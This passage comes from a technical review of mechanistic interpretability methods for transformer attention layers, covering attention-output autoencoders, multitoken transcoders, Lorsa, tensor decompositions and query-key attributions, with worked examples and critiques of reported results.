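where $x_s$ is the normalised residual-stream vector. Every term belongs to one head and one source token. Kissane and colleagues call this split direct feature attribution. It is exact if one takes the attention patterns as given, but only up to the ReLU. If one head contributes 4, another contributes −3 and the bias is −2, the feature stays off, even though the first head pushed strongly for it.

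The formula resembles the CP form of the output-value tensor, which also sums over heads and source tokens. However, a CP component reads the same direction in every head, and only its loading varies. An autoencoder feature can read a different direction, $W_V^{(h)\top} w_{i,h}$, in each head. Finding that these directions are nearly parallel across heads for most features would be good evidence for the sharing that CP assumes. Kissane and colleagues don't report this comparison.

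They also use a measure that takes less compute and needs no text. They split a feature's decoder direction into one slice per head and take the length of each slice as a share of the total. But this share depends on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. Multiplying a head's $W_V$ by ten and dividing its block of $W_O$ by ten leaves the model unchanged, but it makes that head's part of the training data ten times larger. The autoencoder's training loss would then give more weight to errors in reconstructing that head, and the head's share would grow.

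### How good the dictionaries were

Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder for every layer of GPT-2 small and for one layer each of Gemma 2B and a small two-layer model. The table shows some of these autoencoders.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 24,576 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 49,152 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
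| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 24,576 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 24,576 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Two-layer model, layer 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" is 100% if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the real attention output, and 0% if it predicts no better than with the output set to zero. Zeroing one attention layer's output usually harms prediction much less than zeroing the residual stream, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for other sites in the model.

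For the last column, two of the paper's authors judged 30 random features from each autoencoder, excluding dead ones. They found a clear explanation for an average of 80% of the features across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The uncertainty is large because they judged only 30 features per layer. For layer 8, the 95% interval is 41% to 77%.

Three kinds of feature appeared in all three models. Some track the general topic, such as pets, and others track the local context, such as being inside a question that began with "Which". Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the same word earlier in the text. In the two-layer model, one such feature predicts "board" (for example, when "black" recurs after "blackboard"), and a single induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in its activation.

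The same head was the main source of another 586 features, and 450 of these passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 control features. Kissane and colleagues worry that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if many families have one feature per word. It is also unclear what should count as one unit, since an induction head applies a single copying rule but the dictionary splits it into hundreds of features. A single block term with a high rank on the output side could describe the copying.

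The "Which" feature is different, because three heads each account for more than a tenth of its variance. This could be attention superposition, or the three heads could perform the same function independently.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

To find out what each of the 144 heads does, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest share of their decoder direction in that head and looked for a common theme. Features in the first four layers mostly concerned single words and word pairs. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, with some heads handling reasons and justifications and others handling time and distance. Features in the last layer concerned grammar again.

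All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Another eight had one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two themes. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. The researchers confirmed this without the autoencoder, using texts written to test each task. On these texts, removing head 10.2 reduced the model's performance more than removing any other head in the layer.

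The 90% figure depends on how finely one divides tasks. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a text, but the annotator counted the head as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated. The selection also favours features that come mostly from one head, so the survey couldn't detect work that heads share.

### Two induction heads with different jobs

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and it was unclear why. The features of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had repeated, which suggested that this head responds to longer matches. Kissane and colleagues tested this on random repeated sequences. When only one token matched, head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token after the earlier match, but with two or more matching tokens it put over 0.7 there. Head 5.5 already reached 0.7 with one matching token.

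They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced one earlier token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the induction token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The dictionary led them to look for this difference, but the evidence for it doesn't depend on the dictionary.

### Position in the indirect-object task

"Interpretability in the Wild", which first mapped the indirect-object circuit, found that induction heads pass on a "positional signal" about the repeated name (the wrong answer), but it did not establish what position meant. Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time and found three that mattered most. All three are active on a repeated name, and they differ in whether its first mention came before or after the word "and".

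This suggested that the model tracks the name's place relative to "and" instead of counting tokens. To check, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Changing all the names and adding text both at the start and between the two mentions preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, measured against setting those outputs to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 44%. ACC++ later found a signal in this circuit for "second item in a parallel pair", which fits this account well.

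Kissane and colleagues propose that position relative to "and" is the only signal, but this seems too strong. The percentage of the effect preserved ranged from 29% when the replacement word was "including" to 68% when it was "plus". Either the model treats some other connecting words partly like "and", or it has a second source of information about position.

The dictionaries were also too inaccurate to cover the whole circuit. Reconstructions of layers 1 to 6 roughly preserved the model's preference for the right name, but those of layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 did not reproduce its behaviour well. The name movers and the heads that steer them are in layers 7 to 11. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that each name appears too rarely for the autoencoder to learn its feature.

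### What the features leave out

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the attention patterns. They can repeat the attribution through earlier attention layers back to the input tokens, but only by holding every attention pattern fixed and stopping at each MLP layer.

Treating the attention pattern as fixed can also make the attribution misleading. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends back to "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts where it is most active, and those texts are unlikely to reveal a word that suppresses it.

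In an invented example, a head gives "://" a weight of 0.9, and the token's value adds 4 per unit of weight, so it contributes 3.6. A distracting token then takes 0.6 of the attention, with a value of −0.5 per unit. The weight on "://" shrinks to 0.36 and its contribution to 1.44, while the distractor contributes −0.3. The distractor has lowered the total by 2.46, but the attribution assigns it only −0.3, because the rest of the drop appears as a smaller contribution from "://".

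An attention-output feature also describes only the token that receives the information. Attribution can identify the source tokens in a given text, but no matching feature represents what those tokens have in common. A feature also has no fixed set of heads. It is active whenever the sum over heads is large enough, so one head can contribute most of that sum in one text and another head in the next. Jermyn and colleagues give both problems as reasons to prefer multitoken transcoders, which have a built-in attention step. They add that attention-output autoencoders are easier to train because these can be trained on one token position at a time.

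### Anthropic's experience with attribution graphs

Jermyn and colleagues tried attention-output features in attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. Their existing graphs used cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict the outputs of MLP layers. An arrow between two tokens in these graphs sums the influence along every possible route through the attention heads. When attention-output features are included, the graph shows the layer and token where each attention step happened, and researchers can inspect a feature for that step.

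This made the graphs moderately easier to interpret, but less so than the team had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Jermyn and colleagues present all of this as preliminary and give no numbers for it.

They do give numbers for a related experiment, in which they trained autoencoders on the joined value vectors of many heads. In an 18-layer model, one autoencoder for layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. They take this as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. However, they had chosen those layers because both contained clear induction heads. If the two layers carry similar information, a joint dictionary can represent it once instead of twice, even if neither layer depends on the other to compute it.

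### One encoder per head

A dictionary for the whole layer can mix unrelated heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* by giving each head its own encoder. They wanted to find the heads that make CLIP read text in images, because the word "Goose" on a picture of a cat can make the model identify the cat as a goose.

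Their head-decomposed transcoder computes

$$f = \text{TopK}\big([E_1 z_1;\, \dots;\, E_H z_H] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = D f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and learns to predict the layer's output after $W_O$. Each encoder $E_h$ reads only its own head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. The shared decoder $D$ then combines them. Predicting the final output also means that the training error no longer depends on the arbitrary scale of each head's values.

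Liu and colleagues scored each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. Text features score low because they respond to very different images that contain writing, while object features respond to images that look alike. In the heads whose features had low scores, they stopped the token that summarises the image from attending to the rest of the image. Average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary images.

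To measure how much separate encoders worsen reconstruction, they trained ordinary transcoders, with one encoder for all the heads, at the same size and sparsity. These left 17–23% less of the variance unexplained. But their features drew on almost every head, with the top head typically contributing only 10–14%, so assigning a feature to a single head made little sense.

The benefit of separate encoders depended on how Liu and colleagues chose the heads. When they ranked heads using similar images, the ranking's correlation with the measured effect of removing each head in the smallest CLIP model was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the ordinary transcoder. In a larger model, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.12. A second method, which checks whether a feature responds to text added to the image, worked about equally well with either design. A version of that check without a dictionary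 did better than both.

Liu and colleagues state explicitly that their design assumes different heads perform different computations. If this is false, separate encoders can miss features. Suppose four heads each carry the same signal of size 1 with independent noise of size 1. An encoder that adds their outputs gets a signal of 4 with noise of 2, twice the signal-to-noise ratio available to a single-head encoder. The ordinary transcoder's mixed features could therefore be an artefact of its training, as Liu and colleagues believe, or they could reflect computations that really are spread across heads. The second possibility would explain its better reconstruction, but so could its having fewer restrictions.

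Evidence from another vision transformer favours sharing one encoder across heads. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how unevenly activity was distributed over a layer's 12 heads, and compared this with random groups of the same dimensions. Activity was only slightly more uneven across the real heads, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. The same was true of the heads' contributions to the model's output. This is consistent with the success of the CLIP intervention, which needs only a few heads that specialise in text. Separate encoders could suit those heads but be a poor choice for the rest of the layer.

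## Sparse dictionaries with a built-in attention step

An autoencoder trained on attention outputs receives only information that has already reached the destination token. If a dictionary has its own attention step, each feature can read information at a source token, move it along an attention pattern and write it at the destination. Researchers built such dictionaries mainly to study attention superposition, in which computations are spread across shared heads.

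### Five attention units in two heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly tested whether two attention heads could reproduce the computation of five. They defined five attention units, each with its own attention pattern $A^{(i)}$ and output-value matrix $W^{(i)}$. They kept the matrices fixed and randomized the patterns and the residual stream in every sample. The target was the sum of the five units' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

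A smaller model then had to match this target with only two heads. It learned a 2 × 5 matrix that mixed the five patterns into two and, in the same proportions, the five output-value matrices into two. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th column of the mixing matrix, the two heads together produce, before the ReLU,

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i^\top m_j) \sum_{s} A^{(i)}_{ts}\, W^{(j)} x_s.$$

The terms with $i=j$ are the five units. The other terms are interference, which moves the content of unit $j$ along the pattern of unit $i$. "Keep … in bay" is an error of this kind. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so the model can't avoid interference if it keeps all five units. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for example, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs have −0.81.

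The trained model arranged the five units in a geometry much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The patterns and the output-value matrices were both highly sparse. Sparsity was again important, since superposition mostly disappeared when the output-value matrices were dense.

This shows that two heads can hold five units if someone supplies the patterns. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The toy model could mix patterns in any proportions, including negative ones.

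Two heads can share a task without superposition, as an older toy model illustrates. It used skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one, as "keep" and "in" predict "mind". According to *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, one head in a two-head model learned to make a prediction from any source token, and the other cancelled that prediction if the source token was the wrong one. Each head had a clear function, so the researchers who studied the model thought this was more like building a complex feature from simple ones than like superposition.

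### Attention replacement layers

The most direct way to undo attention superposition is to train a much wider attention layer to imitate the original, so that every unit can have a head to itself. Jermyn and colleagues tried this first and called the result an attention replacement layer. To keep the new heads simple, they looked for a penalty on complexity with the right incentives, and settled on

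$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

for each head. The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

Two small cases show why $\beta$ has to lie in that range. Suppose the original layer has two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with one singular value of 1 in both matrices. In separate heads, their total penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. In a single head, both nuclear norms are 2, so the penalty is $4^\beta$. This is more than 2 if $\beta > \tfrac12$, so the penalty separates them. Now suppose an induction head matches tokens with $N$ query-key dimensions and copies $M$ dimensions of information. The penalty is $(NM)^\beta$ for one head and $M N^\beta$ for $M$ heads that each copy one dimension. The second is larger if $\beta < 1$, so the penalty keeps the induction head whole.

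Some heads in the replacement layers implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues blame the training setup. They had trouble scaling to large numbers of heads and had no clear measure for comparing the many design choices. They still think the approach could probably work, but not easily.

### The multitoken transcoder

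Their next design was less ambitious because it borrows its attention patterns from the original model. The multitoken transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input for a whole text at once, in three steps:

1. At every source token $s$, an encoder computes the activation of each feature, $f_r(s) = \text{ReLU}(v_r^\top x_s + b_r)$.
2. Each feature $r$ has a learned head loading $n[h,r]$ for every head. These loadings combine the heads' patterns into a pattern for that feature, which carries its activations to the destination token $t$: $g_r(t) = \sum_{s \le t}\big(\sum_h n[h,r]\,A^{(h)}_{ts}\big) f_r(s)$.
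3. A decoder adds up the features' output directions, $\sum_r g_r(t)\, u_r$.

The list of patterns includes an extra one in which every token attends only to itself. A feature that uses only this pattern behaves like part of an MLP layer, so the transcoder can also learn to predict the residual stream after both the attention and the MLP step. Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the source activations. A second, much weaker penalty on negative inputs to the ReLU prevents features from dying by pulling inactive ones back towards the threshold.

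Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clean attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, and its output changes sign after the reversal. A common but unexplained type attends to the current token and, with a negative sign, to the one before. No single softmax head can do this because attention weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that these features might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, much as edge detectors do in images.

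### The cost of tying each feature to one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, these transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern.

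The CP experiments on BERT didn't include this comparison between shared and unshared terms. Here sharing clearly helps, at least for the information that heads move. The comparison doesn't involve the query-key matrices, because both kinds of transcoder use the original attention patterns.

It is less clear whether this is superposition. If two heads copy the same information in the same situations, one shared feature can replace two single-head features even if neither head does anything else. Features that subtract one pattern from another also have no single-head equivalent. Jermyn and colleagues treat the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

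Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it matters that a transcoder learns what to move at the same time as how to move it. In one comparison, they took features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and moved each through whichever original head carried it most in the given text. The transcoder's features looked only slightly cleaner. In another, they trained an encoder purely as a sparse autoencoder, then trained a single-head decoder to make the best use of its features. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a normal single-head transcoder. The reconstructions were slightly better when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise about the same or substantially worse. The choice of features therefore seems to depend on where heads attend, which training a dictionary at one site can't take into account.

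### A CP decomposition with a ReLU

The multitoken transcoder is closer to a tensor decomposition than its origins suggest. Leave out the extra pattern and suppose that the encoder were linear, with no ReLU and no biases. Putting $f_r(s) = v_r^\top x_s$ into the three steps above gives the CP form of a layer's output described earlier. The prediction would match the real layer on every input if, for every head $h$,

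$$W_{OV}^{(h)} = \sum_r n[h,r]\; u_r v_r^\top.$$

This is a CP decomposition of the stacked output-value matrices, with one term per feature, though Jermyn and colleagues don't make this connection. Training such a linear transcoder would differ from fitting a CP decomposition directly to the weights, because errors would count more in directions that occur often on real text.

The ReLU allows the transcoder to benefit from having more features than dimensions. Suppose a head copies the plane containing the three features at 120 degrees unchanged, and the transcoder has three terms with $v_r = w_r$. For a token that carries only feature 2, the linear activations are $-\tfrac12$, 1 and $-\tfrac12$. The decoder can still produce the right output by letting the extra contributions cancel, but all three terms are active for a single feature. Two perpendicular terms could produce the same output,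 so the third is redundant. With a ReLU, the activations are 0, 1 and 0, and one term is enough to produce the output.

Likewise, a linear version of a whole layer gains nothing from more terms than the number of heads times the head dimension. With the ReLU and the sparsity penalty, a dictionary of 100,000 features can be useful because only a few of them are active on each token. The training text can then help determine directions that the weights alone do not fix.

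However, the transcoder no longer decomposes the weights. In the example, the three terms $w_r w_r^\top$ add up to 1.5 times the matrix they are supposed to explain, and the output is correct only because the ReLU switches two of them off. Apart from the biases, the active features for each source token form a short CP expression for what the heads do with that token, and this expression may differ from one token to the next. These expressions are not guaranteed to stay accurate on text unlike the training data, whereas an exact decomposition of the weights would hold for any text.

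A transcoder feature, like a CP term, reads the same direction in every head. So if two heads read a concept along different directions, representing it takes two features.

### How many dimensions a unit moves

Each transcoder feature can move only one dimension of information, so a computation that moves several dimensions should appear as a group of features with similar head loadings. Jermyn and colleagues found such groups for induction, induction in code, position in a sentence, and delimiters. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

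In tensor terms, a group with identical loadings is a block term whose rank is the size of the group. The weights determine only the spaces that such a block reads from and writes to, so the individual directions within those spaces come from the ReLU and the preference for sparsity.

Jermyn and colleagues expected to find many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. They sorted the loading vectors into $k$ groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and varied $k$ over several orders of magnitude. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no separate populations. They concluded that attention units probably form a continuum from narrow to broad. If so, a block-term decomposition of attention would need blocks of many different ranks, with no natural rank to choose in advance. However, k-means always returns $k$ groups, even if the data have no real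 divisions, so the sizes of particular groups mean little.

The spread may have been smooth because units extend over several layers and a single-layer transcoder captures only part of each. Jermyn and colleagues checked this with the attention value SAEs from the previous section, which take as input the value vectors of all the heads in layers 4 and 10. They measured each feature's loading on a head by the length of its decoder direction in that head, and found the same smooth distribution. However, these lengths depend on the arbitrary scale of each head's values.

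The two-layer autoencoder needed half the L0 of the single-layer autoencoders at equal error, and its normalised error was about 0.3 lower at equal L0. But the scoring may exaggerate its advantage. Jermyn and colleagues combined the errors of the single-layer autoencoders by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt2$. If the error is the usual share of variance left unexplained, and the two layers vary equally, the correct divisor is 2, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ overstates the combined error by 41%.

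### Lorsa

The multitoken transcoder can show which tokens a feature connects, but it can't explain the attention patterns it borrows. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) describes low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which computes its own patterns. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small units that each read from one direction and write to one direction. The paper calls these units heads, although they resemble dictionary features more than ordinary attention heads.

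Units share query-key weights in groups. If $g(i)$ is the group of unit $i$, the unit computes

$$z_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A^{(g(i))}_{ts}\; v_i^\top x_s,$$

where the pattern $A^{(g)}$ comes from that group's own queries, keys and softmax. At each destination token, only the $K$ units with the largest $z_i(t)$ contribute, and the output is the sum of $z_i(t)\,u_i$ over them. Training minimises the squared difference from the output of the original layer.

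A transcoder applies its nonlinearity at the source token, before the information moves, while Lorsa applies it at the destination. Without the selection step, Lorsa would be an ordinary attention layer with one head per group. He and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare a group with an original head. The sum for $z_i(t)$ splits exactly into one contribution per source token. It involves only one attention pattern, so attribution is simpler than for an autoencoder feature that collects contributions from many heads.

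He and colleagues trained Lorsas on every layer of two models:

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12, with 64 dimensions | 32, with 128 dimensions |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query-key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units per set | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
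| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Llama's heads share keys and values, so the real number is about 42 million rather than 64 million.

#### What the units do

In Pythia 160M, Lorsa units reproduced several known kinds of attention head, often in a narrower form. For example, one unit performs induction only for the word "you". It attends from words such as "thank" or "with" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word, then promotes "you" as the next token. Two of the model's original heads, both of which perform induction, contribute almost equally to this unit.

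Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B shows how units combine. When the model reads "36+62=", three units pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other units identify 62 in the same way, from its last digit and two overlapping ranges. Sparse autoencoder features follow very similar rules.

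Other units in Llama attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He et al. suggest these units keep the topic available for later predictions.

He and colleagues compared Lorsa's interpretability with that of sparse autoencoders of the same size. They had GPT-4o describe each unit or feature from texts where it was strongly active, then predict its values on other texts from the description alone. The test covered activations and source-token contributions in each of Pythia's 12 layers, with 100 units or features per group. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so the two methods probably do differ in some layers, but neither is consistently easier to interpret. Both scored lower in the deeper layers.

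#### Units spread over several heads

He et al. also measured how much each original head in Pythia contributes to each Lorsa unit. They expressed each head's output as a combination of the directions the Lorsa units write, and averaged the coefficients over more than a million tokens. They counted a unit as belonging to several heads if no single head supplied more than 90% of it.

In their main text, He and colleagues put the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, but the detailed breakdown in their appendix gives about half. There, half the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% figure matches the share that needs three or more heads, though they don't say whether they meant this. Both figures depend on the threshold. A unit with 85% of its output from one head counts as spread over at least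 two, though many people would assign it to that head.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues tested whether Lorsa needs new attention patterns. With the query-key weights fixed at their original values, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance unexplained. Training them from a random start reduced this to 11.3%, and training them from the original values reduced it to 11.2%. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something the original query-key weights don't contain. But training the weights removes only about a tenth of the remaining error, so the original patterns account for most of Lorsa's accuracy. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide from the same team at Fudan University, strongly recommends starting from the original weights.

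#### Why the query-key weights stayed large

Ideally, each Lorsa unit would compare one property of the destination token with one property of the source token. He et al. couldn't make this work. In Pythia, accuracy fell sharply when the units had fewer than 64 query-key dimensions, the number in an original head, even with the same total number of parameters. It also fell sharply when there were fewer sets of query-key weights than original heads. Sharing weights within groups was a compromise that kept each set large while keeping resource use manageable.

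He et al. suggest that some units may really need many dimensions. For example, an induction unit has to compare the current token with many possible "previous token is X" features.

The experiment counts against splitting attention patterns into simple patterns, but is less informative about splitting scores into simple terms. Suppose a head attends to names in the current clause, and a token's score rises by 3 if it is a name and by 3 if it is in the clause. Of four tokens, one has both properties, one has each property alone, and one has neither. The token with both gets 91% of the attention because softmax acts on the total score. If two units each scored one property and had their own softmax, the average of their patterns would give that token only 48%. Rank-one terms can describe the head exactly if they are added before the softmax, as in a CP decomposition. Lorsa adds its units after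 the softmax, so each unit needs enough dimensions to produce a complete pattern by itself.

#### Inactive units and unexplained variance

Most Lorsa units were inactive, as were most features of the attention autoencoders that He and colleagues trained for comparison, despite a search for better settings. The figure of 32,000 units per layer therefore overstates how many the method found. The team later linked the inactivity to the low rank of attention outputs, which led to active subspace initialisation.

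Lorsa also had a larger error than a sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters and active elements in the one Pythia layer where He and colleagues compared them. Lorsa has the harder task, because it has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, while the autoencoder receives the output it has to reconstruct. The two methods' errors were correlated in size and direction, so both may miss the same parts of the output.

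The early version also had trouble with connections between layers. In their first attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa units that work together through queries and keys, as induction requires.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* at ICLR. It reports a new kind of unit, the subtoken induction head, which matches characters instead of whole tokens. It also describes an early attempt to replace every layer of a toy transformer with sparse components, which revealed clear circuits across the whole model. The revised paper still claims that Lorsa is about as interpretable as sparse autoencoders and better for discovering circuits.

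### Complete replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs, replaced only the MLP layers and kept the original attention layers. Barez and colleagues described the same arrangement in November 2026.

OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models in February 2026, according to the news list in *Llamascopium*, its software library for sparse dictionaries. These models use transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsas for the attention layers, so every step in a graph passes through sparse features. By April, anyone could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

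The Lorsas that Neuronpedia hosts for this model have about 16,000 units per layer, eight times the width of the residual stream, with 64 active per token. A unit in layer 27 labeled "say 'replace'" raises the next-token scores of "replace", "replacement" and "substitution", but its strongest effect is on the Chinese word for "replace".

"Complete" here means that both kinds of layer have a replacement, not that the replacements are exact. The Lorsas for Pythia left about 11% of the variance unexplained in the experiment on query-key weights, and errors of this kind can accumulate over many layers.

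The attention patterns also remain partly unexplained. OpenMOSS's guide includes an example configuration for Qwen3-1.7B with 65,536 units but only 16 sets of query-key weights, the same number as the layer's original heads. Every 4,096 units therefore share one attention pattern, so knowing which unit moved information explains little about why it attended to a particular token. The graphs address this with a separate step. For each Lorsa unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the individual features that contribute most to its attention and the most important feature pairs, each with one feature at the destination token and one at the source.

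## Explaining where a head attends by pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder describes one vector at a time, but its features can still explain an attention score, which depends on two vectors. The score is bilinear, so when both tokens' vectors are written as sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. The methods in this section all start from that sum and differ mainly in which pairs they keep.

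### A score as a table

Suppose an autoencoder writes the residual stream at token $t$ as

$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i + b + e_t,$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b$ is the decoder's bias and $e_t$ is whatever the autoencoder missed. Writing the source token $s$ the same way and multiplying out gives

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e.$$

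The coefficient in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary, and the activations depend on the text.

Here is an invented example. The destination token has the features "follows a title" (activation 2) and "past tense" (activation 1). The source token has "is a name" (1.5) and "is a relative's name" (1). The coefficient for "follows a title" with "is a name" is 1, so that pair contributes 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. The full table of contributions might be:

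| Destination ↓ / source → | Is a name | Is a relative's name | Bias | Error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a title | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 6.2 |
| Past tense | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bias | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 8.5 |

The bias column is the same for every source token, so its 1.1 cancels in the softmax. The bias row varies between source tokens, so it still affects where the head attends. In this example, it adds 1.2 to the score for names, whatever the destination token contains.

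The errors contribute only 0.5 here, but they can matter much more in practice because both tokens have them. If the features captured 90% of what the head reads from each token, the pairs of features (with the biases) would account for only about 81% of the score.

The largest entries also may not determine where the head attends. Suppose the text contains a second name that isn't a relative's but whose other entries are the same. Its score is 5.8, which is 2.7 lower, and the whole difference comes from the "relative's name" column. If these are the only two tokens, the head gives the relative's name 94% of its attention. The pair "follows a title" and "is a name" adds 3.0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect how the head divides its attention between them.

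### Query-key attributions

Kamath and colleagues applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku and called the terms query-key attributions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and built attribution graphs from the features. To find the heads worth explaining, they calculated how much of each connection between features at different tokens passed through each head. For a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$, and a target feature in the next layer with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$, the share of head $h$ is

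$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{(h)}\, v_s\big)\, A^{(h)}_{ts}.$$

They then expanded the scores of the heads with the largest shares and listed the terms by size.

Having features at every layer keeps the number of paths between features manageable. A feature can influence another several layers later through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Between adjacent layers, each path passes through only one head. The drawback is that influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear, so a graph may apply only to the prompt it was built from.

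#### Finding Aunt Sally

In the text about visiting Aunt Sally, the relevant heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the "Sally" token, but only in the input to the chosen heads' query-key matrices. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally." They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result, apparently because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

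The attributions also showed how "Sally" came to carry the information that it follows "Aunt". Earlier heads matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", then copied the title information to "Sally".

In a variant of the example, the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary". At the repeat, "Mary" features match "token after 'Mary'" features, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other, while the mixed pairs contribute little. The table of feature pairs therefore has two strong entries on its diagonal and weak ones elsewhere. Such a table has a rank of at least two, so one rank-one term can't describe even this single score. Kamath and colleagues add that the real table contains several more independent pairs.

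#### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads, which they called concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together. Another group, the discordance heads, did so when they clashed. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

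A CP decomposition would describe this kind of sharing as one comparison with positive loadings in some heads and negative loadings in others. The same heads also checked sums. When asked whether 18+5=23, the model matched a feature for numbers five apart with the "5".

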